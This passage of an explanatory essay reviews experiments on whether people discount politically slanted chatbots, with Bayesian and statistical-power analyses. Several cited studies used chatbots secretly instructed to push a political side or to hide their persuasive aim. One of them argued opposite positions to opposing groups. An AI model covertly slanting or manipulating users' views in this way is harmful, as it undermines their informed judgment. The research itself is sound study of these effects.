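He and colleagues used political slant instead of nationality. They built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same on the right. Before using a chatbot, participants saw a list of some of its news sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Blue and red badges marked the political orientation of each citation.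 The researchers never told participants outright that a chatbot was liberal or conservative, but most worked it out.

The 705 participants began by rating their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and each half included some that would be good news for Democrats and some that would be good news for Republicans. Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. The chatbot had to start with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable, and then give its reasons and sources. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

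| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both chatbots in turn | Average change in trust, one chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, verdict True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, verdict False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, verdict Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, verdict False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, verdict True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, verdict Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

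A change of almost one point is large on a scale with only four points between its ends. Participants rated the same headline twice within minutes, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. This would exaggerate the effect of the verdicts, but there is no obvious reason it would hide an effect of the chatbot's politics.

Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot had been designed to lean the user's way. If one rating change were picked at random from users of a like-minded chatbot and another from users of an opposed one, the first would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no effect of the chatbot's perceived politics.

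They did find an interaction for true headlines that were far from the user's politics. They placed users, chatbots and headlines on a seven-point political scale, using each user's own impression of the chatbot. Let *h* be the distance between the user and the headline. In their model, each additional point of distance between the user and the chatbot changed the rise in trust by

0.099 − 0.051*h*.

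When a headline is one point away from the user, each point of political distance between the chatbot and the user changes the chatbot's effect on trust by about +0.05, so the chatbot's politics hardly matter. When the headline is four points away, each point changes the effect by about −0.1, so a chatbot four points from the user would raise trust by about 0.4 less than one that shared the user's politics.

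That would be a sizeable part of an average rise of 0.93, but the formula relies on the effect being linear. When He and colleagues compared groups directly, distant chatbots did significantly worse than moderately distant ones, but not significantly worse than the closest ones. The interaction was also absent in the second study, though most of its participants had chosen a chatbot close to their own politics.

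A typical case might be a Democrat who asks the right-leaning chatbot about a true headline that makes Republicans look good. The chatbot confirms it, but she would expect a right-leaning chatbot to do that even if the headline were false. This seems to be the only situation in the experiment where users gave a correct verdict less weight because of the chatbot's politics.

The chatbots' politics mattered much more when participants chose which one to use. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. So people who would believe a fact-check from the other side may seldom see one, and a model's perceived politics could affect beliefs mainly by influencing which model people ask.

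It's also unclear how much of the trust was in the chatbots themselves. Both had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible, so a user could ignore a chatbot's political slant and believe Snopes. Users might trust a slanted chatbot less if it relied only on partisan sources.

### When users notice the slant

People may follow a slanted chatbot because they don't realize it's slanted. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. None of them knew beforehand that the chatbot might be biased.

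In one task, people gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to favour. On such topics, Democrats who had used the conservative chatbot became more supportive than Democrats who had used the neutral one, and their odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high. Republicans who had used the liberal chatbot became less supportive.

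On topics that liberals tend to favour, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot raised support no more than the neutral one did, apparently because even the neutral chatbot had moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

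At the end, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. Of those who had used a slanted version, 54% recognized the bias. The researchers found no significant difference in how far views shifted between the people who recognized it and those who didn't.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. About a hundred people noticed the bias, or roughly 25 for each combination of party and chatbot, and Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to show an effect. Some people may also have recognized the bias only when they read the question, after they had revised their budgets. And those who noticed it may have read more closely and absorbed more of the chatbot's argument, which could have cancelled out any protection that came from noticing the bias. People who reported knowing more about AI than average did seem to move a little less on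 some questions, but that evidence is also weak.

The conversations suggest a reason why noticing a chatbot's slant might not help much. GPT-4's classification of the budget discussions showed no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the three versions. All of them relied on techniques such as appeals to values and authority, but they raised different subjects. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A user may know that she is talking to a conservative chatbot, but she would still have to work out for herself what the city would lose by spending less on education.

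Slanted text may influence people even when the chatbot has not been told to favour one side. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in response to simple questions, can shift users' social and political opinions. Most people in the covenant marriage task used the chatbot in a similar way, and about 81% of opening questions simply asked what the topic was.

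Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics partly so that people would have few firm opinions to defend. Their chatbots also had no brand, so the experiment shows how people respond to slanted text rather than to a partisan reputation.

### Do people presume that machines are objective?

He and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect a *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate. They cite earlier research in which naming AI as the source of news made people see less partisan bias in it. If people assume this objectivity, they may give a chatbot with a political slant more benefit of the doubt than a human with the same slant.

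However, most participants in that experiment could tell which way the chatbots leaned, so they can't have presumed that the chatbots were neutral. They might have presumed something narrower, such as that even a right-leaning chatbot won't call a headline true when its sources contradict it. He and colleagues didn't test this, and they had no human fact-checkers for comparison.

Hegemann compared AI with human fact-checkers in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation among Republicans*. Republicans have a particular reason to prefer AI, since 70% of them said in a 2019 survey that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed of 17 posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading. Each misleading post was equally likely to carry a fact-check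 from "fact-checkers", "other users" or "AI", or to carry none. Participants could react to posts, share them or comment, as on a real site.

Among people who engaged with at least one post, engagement with misleading posts was 57.5% without a fact-check. A fact-check from AI lowered it by 2.3 percentage points and one from other users by 2.1. Fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0, which was not statistically significant. Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worst, because Yaqub and colleagues had found in 2020 that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts. AI also outperformed fact-checkers when she weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally.

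In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) suggests one possible explanation, that Republicans see AI as less biased than both fact-checkers and other users. She didn't ask participants how biased they thought each source was, and her results fit only part of this explanation, because AI did better than professional fact-checkers but no better than other users. If people presumed that machines are more objective than humans, AI should have done better than both. It seems simpler to suppose that Republicans distrust professional fact-checkers and are more willing to listen to almost anyone else.

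The effects are also small. The AI fact-check lowered engagement by 2.3 points from 57.5%, preventing about one in 25 engagements. A result for an unnamed "AI" may not apply to a politicized brand, since Renault and colleagues found that responses to fact-checks split by party when people knew the fact-checks came from Grok.

Another way to test the presumption is to change only the stated author of a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by only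 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Support rose about one point more with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

This supports the view that people follow the content, but not the idea that they find machines more credible. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred human sources to AI for news and public health messages. That preference had little or no effect on persuasion here, except perhaps among older participants, who were less persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label matters little because AI-written arguments tend to be logical and based on evidence, which most people find credible whoever the author is. They collected their data in July 2024 and chose policies that don't divide the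 parties much, so participants had little political reason to resist.

People's own ratings of objectivity don't settle the question either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated the chatbot as more objective had changed their views more in three of the four groups. But they rated it after the conversation, and people may well call a chatbot objective because it has just convinced them. Goel and colleagues asked a similar question about AI in general and found no sign that people who saw it as objective were easier to persuade.

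### Following wrong answers

If people follow a chatbot whose politics they distrust, they may also follow it when it is wrong. When He and colleagues' chatbots wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second. The chatbots' mistakes weren't random, though, and the headlines that misled them may also have been ones people were unsure about.

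These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a fact-checker has to be before it does more good than harm. Suppose that it gives a correct verdict on a share *a* of true headlines and calls the rest false. Using the averages from the first study, trust in true headlines changes by

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*).

This is zero when *a* is about 0.51. At 85% accuracy, trust rises by about 0.65 points on average, but for the 15% of headlines the model gets wrong, people trust the truth less than before they asked.

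He and colleagues' chatbots did well by this standard, correctly judging 80% to 91% of true headlines. But they could search the web and were instructed to consult fact-checking organisations. In an earlier experiment they cite, ChatGPT had neither advantage and labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. The other verdicts may not all have been "false", but in He and colleagues' first study, even "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points.

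Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about foreign propaganda. If people adopt a rival country's arguments even when they know where the chatbot comes from, requiring companies to disclose its origin may not protect people much. Their own chatbot told supporters of surveillance that it is unnecessary and opponents that it is necessary. On average, people moved towards the position it defended, and if both groups moved, at least one moved away from the better answer.

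## Why the experiments disagree

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a strong partisan warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. By contrast, a Chinese label had no detectable effect on the persuasiveness of a similar chatbot, and people mostly followed fact-checks from chatbots on the other political side. But even with the strong warning, ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect, so people in that experiment also followed much of what the chatbot told them. The experiments differ mainly in how much people discount what a chatbot says and what leads them to do so, and less in whether they discount it at all.

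The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people learned about the chatbot | Brand in the cue | Outcome | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It favours the other party | Real | Agreement with an economic claim | 2,144 | 28% less persuasion |
| Renault and colleagues | It is Grok, or Perplexity | Real | Belief in a fact-checked claim | 1,592 | Split by party for Grok only |
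| Liu and colleagues | It is American, or Chinese | Invented | Agreement with an opinion | 403 | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | It uses certain news outlets | None | Trust in a headline | 705 | Small difference, for true headlines |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | It is an AI, or an AI told to persuade | None | Support for a policy | 1,500 | None for "AI", about half for intent |
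| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* | Chatbots can be told to persuade | None | Political opinions | 3,208 | 48% less persuasion |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what participants learned about the chatbot and in sample size. The choice of outcome matters mainly when a study measures trust instead of belief. Doubts about cause and effect weaken some findings, but not the two that conflict most directly.

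### What people learned about the chatbot

The best evidence about cues comes from experiments that changed the cue and kept everything else the same. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, British adults talked to one chatbot about one of 60 policies. An "AI-generated" label made no difference to how far their opinions shifted. Other participants saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and their opinions shifted by an average of 6.3 points instead of 13.1. People learned almost nothing new from the label alone, since at least 98% of those who never saw it also knew they were talking to an AI.

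Other cues that only identify the speaker have also had little effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people and found that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy beliefs even when they thought it was human.

The Chinese label resembles these cues more than it resembles a partisan warning, because it contained no accusation against the model and didn't make people rate the model as noticeably less objective. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the effect of a foreign origin, and their experiment is a poor test of perceived bias if the label created little of that bias.

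Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that Americans may feel less immediate hostility towards China than towards the other party. That could be part of the answer, but a cue can work without any hostility to a group. The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* mentioned no party or country, only that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Together with a more specific version, it cut persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The undirected message that had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gave people no such motive to suspect.

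In one of the two light-touch studies, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This specific warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points out of 100, about the same as the 3.2-point reduction from the general warning. That is some evidence against the idea that partisan warnings work by telling people which claims to doubt, but the comparison is imprecise because each group had only about 400 people.

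A percentage reduction depends on how much persuasion there was to lose, so the 48% doesn't mean that a general warning is nearly twice as powerful as a partisan one. Pooled across both studies, the light-touch warnings removed about two points on a 100-point scale. The strong partisan warning removed 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 8.5% of the scale's length.

A brand's political reputation seems to matter more than whether the brand is real. Perplexity is a real brand, like Grok, but its name didn't divide people by party. No experiment has yet tested a partisan warning, a famous brand and a foreign origin on the same chatbot, so any ranking of these cues relies on comparing studies that also used different topics, models and samples.

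### Opinions, headlines and stated trust

The results don't divide by whether people were judging opinions or facts, so a tendency to discount a slanted chatbot only on matters of opinion wouldn't by itself explain the disagreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with a disputed statement, as did Liu and colleagues, but their results differed. Renault and colleagues also got different results from He and colleagues, though both teams measured reactions to fact-checks.

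The difference between belief and stated trust matters more. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A message designed to discredit AI as a source lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The light-touch warnings roughly halved persuasion, but trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the discrediting message worked and the warnings didn't.

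An experiment can also fail to find a discount because there was little persuasion to reduce. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the conversations changed how the 1,983 participants felt about the two parties. An out-party chatbot that agreed with them, for example, made them warmer towards the other side. But people's own positions on the issue didn't shift noticeably, whichever chatbot they talked to. With almost no change to reduce, this result isn't evidence that a party label has no effect on persuasion.

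### How small an effect the studies could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of *n* people and a true difference of *d* standard deviations, it is roughly

power = Φ(*d*√(*n*/2) − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The effect of the strong partisan warning was about 0.22 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 536 people in each group, which gives them a power of around 95% for an effect of that size. Liu and colleagues had roughly 200 people per label, which gives

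Φ(0.22 × √100 − 1.96) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60.

If the Chinese label had been as damaging as the partisan warning, a study of this size would still have missed the effect about four times in ten.

Even a 60% chance of detecting the loss is probably an overestimate, because Liu and colleagues' chatbot moved people by only 0.59 standard deviations, whereas ChatGPT had moved the control group by 0.84. A 28% loss from that smaller change is about 0.165 standard deviations, which the study had about a 38% chance of detecting. It would have needed almost 580 people per label to reach the usual target of 80%. For the surveillance topic alone, with about 100 people per label, the chance of detecting such a loss was around one in five.

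Their equivalence test can't rule out such a loss either, because its limit was about half of the average change. The data would have failed the test with any limit below about 45% of that change.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a more informative null result. With about 500 people per group, the 90% confidence interval for the effect of the "AI-generated" label ran from −2.0 to 2.1 points. The chatbot moved unlabelled participants by 12.6 points, so the label is unlikely to have reduced the chatbot's effect by more than about 16%. A similar result for a party label would contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison.

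The tilt towards "no effect" in Liu and colleagues' Bayes factors is large enough to matter here. Their method is approximately

Bayes factor = √*N* × exp(−*t*²/2),

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the observed difference divided by its standard error. Suppose that the label had reduced the average change by exactly 28% in their sample. Then *t* would be about 1.65, and the Bayes factor would still be about 5 to 1 in favour of no effect.

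We can use the same formula in reverse to estimate the difference between the labels on the surveillance topic. The reported Bayes factor of 3.5 implies a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, assuming that half the sample discussed that topic, but it doesn't show which label was more persuasive. If the "Chinese" model was less persuasive, Liu and colleagues observed an effect about as large as the partisan warning's on their one political topic, but in too small a group for it to be significant. If it was more persuasive, sample size is a much weaker explanation for the disagreement, because the observed effect was in the opposite direction from the warning's.

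Low power doesn't explain the result from He and colleagues, who found a significant difference for true headlines. The 11-point gap between like-minded and opposed chatbots is a Cliff's delta of 0.11, which they call negligible. If the trust changes followed a bell curve, that would be about 0.2 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison call an effect of 0.22 meaningful.

The two studies are only roughly comparable, because He and colleagues compared an opposed chatbot with a like-minded one, while DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a warned group with an unwarned one. The chatbot's politics also made no difference for false headlines. Still, some of the disagreement between the two papers is about how to describe an effect of 0.2.

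### Distance that people reported themselves

He and colleagues randomly assigned which chatbot each person in their first study used first, but they couldn't control how politically distant it seemed. Participants rated that distance after finishing the fact-checks. Some may have rated a chatbot's politics as closer to their own because they found its answers convincing. Perceived closeness would then look like a cause of trust when it was partly a result.

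Measuring the political distance between a user and a chatbot on a seven-point scale creates another problem. A moderate in the middle can be at most three points from any chatbot, while someone at either end can be six points away. The people farthest from their chatbots are therefore disproportionately those with strong political views, who might resist a true headline that helps the other party no matter who checks it.

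This problem mainly affects the finding that distant chatbots do worse on distant headlines. It matters less for the overall comparison, which He and colleagues also ran using the lean they designed into each chatbot. Cliff's delta was 0.11 for designed lean and 0.09 for perceived lean, so using perceived lean doesn't seem to have hidden a large average effect.

Goel and colleagues' findings on perceived objectivity and Fisher and colleagues' findings on noticing a bias also rely on self-reports rather than random assignment.

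None of this can explain why the partisan warning and the Chinese label had different results, since the warnings and labels were assigned at random. It does leave some doubt about the Grok result, because Renault and colleagues could control whether people saw Grok's name but not which party they supported. Republicans and Democrats may differ in how much they use X or in how often Grok has answered them correctly. Either difference could make them react differently to its name, even if they never think of a chatbot as having a party.

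## When discounting a slanted model is reasonable

Discounting what a slanted model says can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable for a tenant to discount what a landlords' lobbyist says. Readers from both parties saw a left lean in most models' answers, even when they didn't know which model had written them, so a Republican who is wary of ChatGPT on the minimum wage may be using what she knows about it. She may also be looking for an excuse to ignore an argument she dislikes. She changes her mind less in both cases, so telling them apart requires a standard for how much she ought to discount.

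### How much a slanted source should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how often the source would make its statement if the claim were true, divided by how often it would do so if the claim were false.

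Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a modest rise in the minimum wage would eliminate few jobs, a claim that liberals tend to favour. She asks one of two chatbots about it, either one with no slant on the subject or one slanted towards the claim. The numbers are invented.

| What the chatbot does | How often if the claim is true | How often if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
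|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unslanted, endorses the claim | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Unslanted, rejects it | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Slanted, endorses it | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| Slanted, rejects it | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |

An endorsement from the slanted chatbot raises her belief by only 11 points instead of 30, a discount of about 62%, because she would probably have got the same answer if the claim were false. But if the slanted chatbot rejects the claim, her belief should fall by 39 points, about 30% more than the 30-point fall for the unslanted one.

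How much to discount a chatbot's claim therefore depends on the topic and on which side the chatbot takes. A reader who knows that it leans left on the minimum wage has reason to doubt it when it supports an increase and to listen closely when it opposes one, but not to discount everything it writes.

A reader who knows the slant also can't be pushed in its direction on average. The slanted chatbot endorses the claim 77.5% of the time, so she can expect her belief in the claim to rise a little after most answers and fall a lot after the few others, and these changes average out to zero.

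The calculation considers only the chatbot's verdict, but chatbots also give reasons. If she can follow an argument about employers' costs, she can judge it without relying much on who made it. She still has to allow for what a slanted source may have left out, which is harder the less she knows about the subject.

### Newspapers and advisers

Some voters seem to discount in roughly this way. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2009) studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used daily surveys of about 32,000 people who had named the newspaper they read most, and compared readers' voting intentions before and after each paper endorsed a candidate. They also estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its ownership and its readers' earlier preferences. For 2000, the estimates were 90% for the New York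 Times, 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News.

In their model, a paper receives information about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if that information clears a threshold *p*. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold. Readers see the endorsement but not the information, so they have to work out what it must have been. The amount they should learn from a Democratic endorsement is proportional to

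φ(*p*)/(1 − Φ(*p*)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *p* and Φ is the share of the curve below it. For a paper with a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, this comes to about 0.2. The corresponding figure for a Republican endorsement from the same paper is about 1.8, or nine times as much.

The survey results fit this pattern. The New York Times was expected to endorse Al Gore, and the Dallas Morning News to endorse George W. Bush, and their endorsements won over less than 1% of each paper's readers. Surprising endorsements from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3%. When Chiang and Knight tested a plain measure of endorsements alongside one weighted by credibility, only the weighted measure helped to explain how readers' voting intentions changed. They take this as support for "complete filtering", in which readers allow for the slant so well that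 it can't systematically help one party.

The result weakens when the analysis allows for separate trends among each newspaper's readers. It is also harder to apply to chatbots, because newspapers have long public records of endorsements and chatbot users have much less history to judge by. Chatbots are new, and their makers replace them every few months.

A slanted adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one, as the political scientist Calvert argued in *The value of biased information* (1985). Imagine a legislator who supports the minimum-wage rise and would change her vote only if her confidence that it eliminates few jobs fell below 15%. The unslanted chatbot in the example above can lower her confidence from 50% to no less than 20%, so its advice never changes her vote. The slanted one can lower it to 11%, so it is the only one worth consulting, even though it is right less often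 overall (67.5% of the time against 80%). Calvert shows that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should seek out like-minded sources, even if they are no easier to consult than others. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a plan.

Most liberals in the experiment by He and colleagues chose a left-leaning fact-checker. That choice alone doesn't prove they have closed minds, but it is defensible only if they listen when the fact-checker contradicts them.

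How much to trust a model depends on its knowledge as well as its slant. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser with less information, a more biased adviser with more information, or both. In the minimum-wage example, a neutral but poorly informed chatbot might endorse the claim 55% of the time if it is true and 45% if it is false. Its endorsement should raise the reader's belief only to 55%, less than the knowledgeable, slanted chatbot's endorsement would.

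### Sound inference or partisan defence

On the more charitable view, people who discount a slanted chatbot are doing rough Bayesian reasoning. The size of the discount that DiGiuseppe and Robison found is easy to defend. A chatbot that endorsed a claim 90% of the time when it was true and 36% of the time when it was false would deserve a discount of about 28% relative to the unslanted one. That slant is milder than the one in the table. The comparison is loose because DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants rated agreement rather than probability.

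Resistance that looks irrational can have a similar explanation. Voters sometimes think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about him, which researchers often attribute to motivated reasoning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that a model of rational decision making can produce the same reaction. For instance, a voter who suspects that a hostile source saves its worst attacks for the candidates it fears most might take an attack as a good sign. Users who argued more with ChatGPT after being warned may also have had good reasons.

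The less charitable view accepts the arithmetic but questions the numbers that people put into it. A reader has to estimate how slanted a source is, and she may use her own politics as the measuring stick. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, work out what happens if she does. In their model, people can't observe the truth directly. They learn which sources to trust by checking, over many questions, how well each source's reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be free of bias. In the long run,

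trust in a source = α + *b*β/*a*.

Here α is the source's accuracy, the correlation between its reports and the truth, and β is its bias, positive for a conservative source and negative for a liberal one. The reader's own reasoning has accuracy *a* and bias *b*. If *a* is small, dividing by it turns a small personal bias into a large difference in trust.

Suppose a liberal source has accuracy α = 0.4 and slant β = −0.6, and two readers are poor at working out the facts for themselves (*a* = 0.2). One has a slight conservative bias (*b* = 0.1) and the other a slight liberal one (*b* = −0.1). The conservative's trust in the source ends up at 0.1 and the liberal's at 0.7, although its true accuracy is 0.4. Both readers' trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 would be exactly 0.6, so the liberal trusts the slanted source more than the more accurate neutral one. Each reader updates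 correctly from what she sees and doesn't realize that her trust in the slanted source is wrong.

A user's decision to discount a slanted model can be a valid inference and still have a partisan origin, so reasonable and partisan discounting are hard to separate. A small bias most distorts the trust of users who know little about a subject such as economics, and these users also most need help with it.

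The model also predicts perceived slant. The liberal source's true bias is −0.6, but the conservative would estimate it at about −0.75 and the liberal at about −0.29. Both would see a left lean, but the conservative would overestimate it and the liberal would underestimate it. A neutral source would look left-leaning to the conservative and right-leaning to the liberal. In the blinded surveys, both parties saw most language models as left-leaning and Republicans saw a stronger lean, as the model predicts for a source that does lean left. The match is only suggestive, because bias in the model means distorting facts, while most of the survey questions were about values.

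If that reading is right, Republicans have good reason to discount a model's answers somewhat on topics where the lean appears, though probably less than they would choose to, and Democrats should discount those answers more than they would like to.

### How people's discounts compare with the standard

A well-calibrated user should discount a model less, or even give its argument extra weight, when it argues against its supposed lean. One test of whether users do this is DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the party line of the person who held it.

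That looks like a blanket discount, but part of the test depends on how they sorted the topics. They counted three misconceptions as going against a Republican's party: that rent control works, that trade deficits are bad and that buying American makes the country wealthier. The last two are close to President Trump's own case for tariffs. A Republican would expect a supposedly liberal chatbot to attack them, so she is right to discount it when it does. The sorting is more convincing for Democrats. The misconceptions counted as going against their party were that tax cuts pay for themselves, that the government should budget like a household and that immigrants take citizens' jobs. ChatGPT argued the liberal side of all three to Democrats who had read that it had a right-wing skew, so its arguments should have been more persuasive.

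The groups were also small once the researchers had divided them by warning and topic. The result indicates that the effect wasn't confined to one kind of misconception, but the discount could have been much smaller for arguments against the supposed lean without the study detecting the difference. Some participants may not have known which party favours rent control, in which case a chatbot that opposed it couldn't have surprised them.

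A blanket discount can also be rational. The warning attributed the slant to skewed training data, and a reader could conclude that the chatbot is unreliable as well as slanted. If she thinks it endorses 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its endorsement should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 57%, and its rejection should lower it to 33%. Both changes are smaller than with the unslanted chatbot, so she would be right to discount it in either direction. The finding therefore counts against the idea that people allowed only for the direction of the slant, but it can't show that party loyalty was the reason they didn't.

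Other warnings haven't made people much more sensitive to direction or topic either. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for protected them no more than a general warning did, and the effect didn't vary detectably across housing policy and 15 other political topics. But these warnings were about instructions to persuade, which differ from a lean. A chatbot instructed to defend a position will do so whether or not the position is true, so its verdict is not evidence on any topic (it has a likelihood ratio of 1), and only its reasons can count.

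Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that people shifted their views less when a model argued against their own party. Party loyalty could explain this, but so could Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a belief from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%. People who start further from a position should usually move less towards it, even if they trust the source completely.

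A sound discount should also depend on how slanted a model really is. In the ChatGPT experiment, the discount followed the slant alleged in the warning. Democrats who read about a right-wing skew discounted the model at least as much as Republicans who read about a liberal one. Yet according to the Polarization Research Lab, blinded readers had rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted towards the Democrats. The Democrats' inference may have been reasonable given what they had read, but it probably left them with a less accurate view of the model.

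Real slant also varies by topic. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models often look moderate on average because their strong positions offset each other. A model may be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others. A reader who treats the whole model as "left-leaning" would adjust for its conservative answers in the wrong direction.

Readers should discount a slanted model least on checkable facts, because they can look at the evidence themselves and the model has less room to mislead them. The headlines that He and colleagues used are a good example. Their left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled at least 88% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, and the right-leaning one at least 80% and 85%. At those minimum rates, a verdict of "True" should raise a reader's confidence that a headline is true from 50% to about 90% with the left-leaning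 chatbot and to about 84% with the right-leaning one. This gap justifies only a small discount, which is what they found.

He and colleagues found that people discounted a chatbot from the other side when it confirmed a true headline that suited that side, which is one of the cases where discounting is reasonable. By the same logic, a Democrat should have doubted a right-leaning chatbot that called a pro-Democratic headline false, but they found no sign of this for false headlines.

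The discount was larger in the ChatGPT experiment than in the fact-checking one. One possible reason is that its economic claims were only partly checkable. Users can't easily verify the effects of a trade deficit in three messages, whereas a fact-checking chatbot supplies links. If people discounted more because they couldn't check, they did what the standard recommends. But the experiments differed in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

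### When the name and the text disagree

Most people don't know how a model answers on a given topic, so they judge it by its name. Names affect trust even when the text is the same. News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) describes a Gallup and Knight Foundation experiment that showed people articles from outlets such as Vox, the Associated Press and Breitbart, with or without the outlet's name. The outlet's reputation affected how trustworthy the articles seemed, and overall people trusted them less when they knew the source.

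Judging a newspaper by its reputation is often sensible, because that reputation comes largely from what it has printed. A chatbot's reputation may instead come from its owner's politics or its advertising. Grok has a conservative reputation, but readers who didn't see its name rated its answers as the furthest left.

Suppose Grok is slanted towards the minimum-wage claim, as in the table, but a reader believes Grok is equally slanted against it. She expects Grok to endorse the claim 40% of the time if the claim is true and only 5% of the time if it is false. She therefore treats an endorsement as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and her belief in the claim rises from 50% to 89%, when it should rise only to 61%. If Grok rejects the claim, she treats this as weak evidence because she expected it, and her belief falls to 39%, when it should fall to 11%.

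She followed Bayes' rule in both cases. A reader who ignored the name and treated Grok as unslanted would have ended at 80% or 20%, which is closer to the truth in both cases. Careful reasoning about a source makes a reader's estimate less accurate if it starts from a reputation for the opposite slant, so a discount needs evidence of how the model answers questions on the topic. A chief executive's donations and a promise to be "anti-woke" are poor evidence of that.

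## What the discount would do in an AI debate

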